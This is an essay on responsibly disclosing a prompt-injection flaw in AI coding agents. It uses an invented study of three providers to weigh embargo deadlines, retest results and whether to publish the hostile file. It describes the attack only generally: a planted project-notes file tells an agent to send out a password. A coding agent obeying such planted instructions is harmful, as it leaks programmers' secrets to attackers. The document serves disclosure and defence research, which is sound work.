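When a developer tells Google Project Zero that it won't fix a flaw, Project Zero immediately publishes the details with an assessment of the developer's reply. This encourages developers to judge reports carefully, since a company can't dismiss a flaw as harmless and also insist that it stay secret. The rule works when one company is affected, but in the invented study, applying it to C on 15 February would expose the customers of A and B, who had no part in C's decision.

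The team therefore waits for the shared date and uses the time to understand C's position. C may have a good argument, for instance that its product asks the programmer before sending anything out and the team's harness skipped that step. If so, the team corrects the paper. If they still disagree, each gives its view to an independent expert, and the paper reports C's reasons alongside the team's. The deadline stays the same whatever rating C gives the flaw, because companies would have another reason to give low ratings if that got them more time.

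A provider's fix may be incomplete, but the study's original approvals don't cover a retest on a new model version. The team should ask for permission to retest in its first letter to the provider, because getting new approvals later could use up most of the embargo.

On the new version, the original hostile file succeeds in 4 of 100 runs, down from 20. The drop is too large to be plausibly due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p < 0.001), but the 95% interval for the new rate is 1.6% to 9.8%, so A has reduced the flaw without removing it. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need to plant 17 files to have at least an even chance of one or more successes at a true rate of 4%, compared with four files at 20%.

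The paper should therefore report both rates and avoid the word "fixed". It should also give the result for the new wordings, which the team wrote before the fix and kept out of its report to A. If those wordings still succeeded in 18 of 100 runs, A would mainly have trained its model to recognise one file.

**A flaw already in use.** Suppose that on 1 March a security company finds hostile files of the same kind in public software projects. Secrecy now protects programmers less, because at least one attacker knows the method. The team tells all three providers that day and shortens the deadline to seven days. It then publishes a warning with advice programmers can follow at once, such as keeping passwords out of any folder an agent can read. The warning doesn't need to include the team's own file.

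Project Zero has made exceptions to its seven-day rule. It lists ten extensions among 2,103 cases, four of them for flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Three of those four took about 100 days. The invented team could make a similar exception if a provider showed that a warning would help attackers more than programmers, but the approver should make that decision, and the team should explain it in the paper.

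An attack is public only once someone has described it well enough for others to repeat it, so a rival's hint on social media that "coding agents leak secrets" doesn't justify publishing early.

### A fixed date or an open embargo

The case for an open-ended embargo is stronger for AI models than for ordinary software. A deadline can't produce a fix that nobody knows how to make, and publication mainly endangers users, who had no part in the delay. If a finding were especially dangerous, such as a prompt that reliably extracted instructions for a biological weapon, few people would want it published merely because 90 days had passed.

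But an embargo that lasts "until the flaw is fixed" depends on somebody deciding what counts as fixed. After releasing its new version, A could say that the fall from 20 successes to 4 was enough, or it could point to the remaining 4 and ask for another six months. Either way, A would control when the public heard about a weakness in its own product. Google Project Zero's decade without deadlines suggests that such a company will often be slow to act.

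When several providers are involved, a fixed date also stops the slowest one from delaying the rest. A team may need more than 90 days when many companies must act together, but it can still set the longer period in advance. Project Zero's longest listed extension, 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of processors from several manufacturers.

Much of the disagreement is about two separate questions, whether to disclose that a flaw exists and whether to disclose how to exploit it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that confidentiality agreements should cover harmful outputs and full prompts. They want researchers to be free to describe the work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay, and to tell governments and other affected developers. Setting a deadline for publishing the general finding, and deciding separately whether to publish the method, would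 meet most of the objections on both sides. For the biological prompt, the researcher could announce after 90 days that a model's safeguards had failed, but never publish the prompt.

### What the paper leaves out

Project Zero publishes technical details, often including code that demonstrates the flaw, because defenders can use them to test whether a fix works. It argues that this gives attackers little help, because its reports typically describe only one of the several parts an attack needs, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have managed without the report.

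That argument doesn't apply well to attacks written in plain language. A jailbreak prompt or a hostile file may be the whole attack, and a person with no technical skill can copy it. *No Safety Without Standards* (Lee, 2024) compares the problem to publishing details of biological hazards, where unrestricted sharing creates a risk for everyone.

Withholding the text also prevents other researchers from repeating the experiment and smaller companies from testing their own agents, and readers have to trust that the attack was as realistic as reported. A vague description may not prevent copying, since a capable attacker could read that "a file of project notes contained an instruction to send a password" and write a similar file in an afternoon.

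The decision should depend on how much the exact text adds to what an attacker already has, and how much harm it could do. In the invented study, the text probably doesn't add much. The address in the original file doesn't work outside the study, though an attacker could replace it in seconds. Releasing the file 30 days after the paper gives companies that build products on the three models time to switch to newer versions or add a defence. If B or C still had no protection in June, the approver could postpone the release once more, by up to 90 days, but would have to give written reasons.

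During the delay, the team can share the hostile file with researchers whose identity and purpose it has checked, and with other providers that want to test their models. The paper includes the success rates for every model and version, a description of the attack, the defence and the full results table. It leaves out the hostile file, the alternative wordings and any transcript that quotes them.

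The team should publish a separate hash for each document before testing, so that readers can still check the dates. They can then verify the plan in May and the hostile file in June. With a single hash of the whole registration bundle, readers could not verify anything on 4 May, because they would need the missing file to recompute it.
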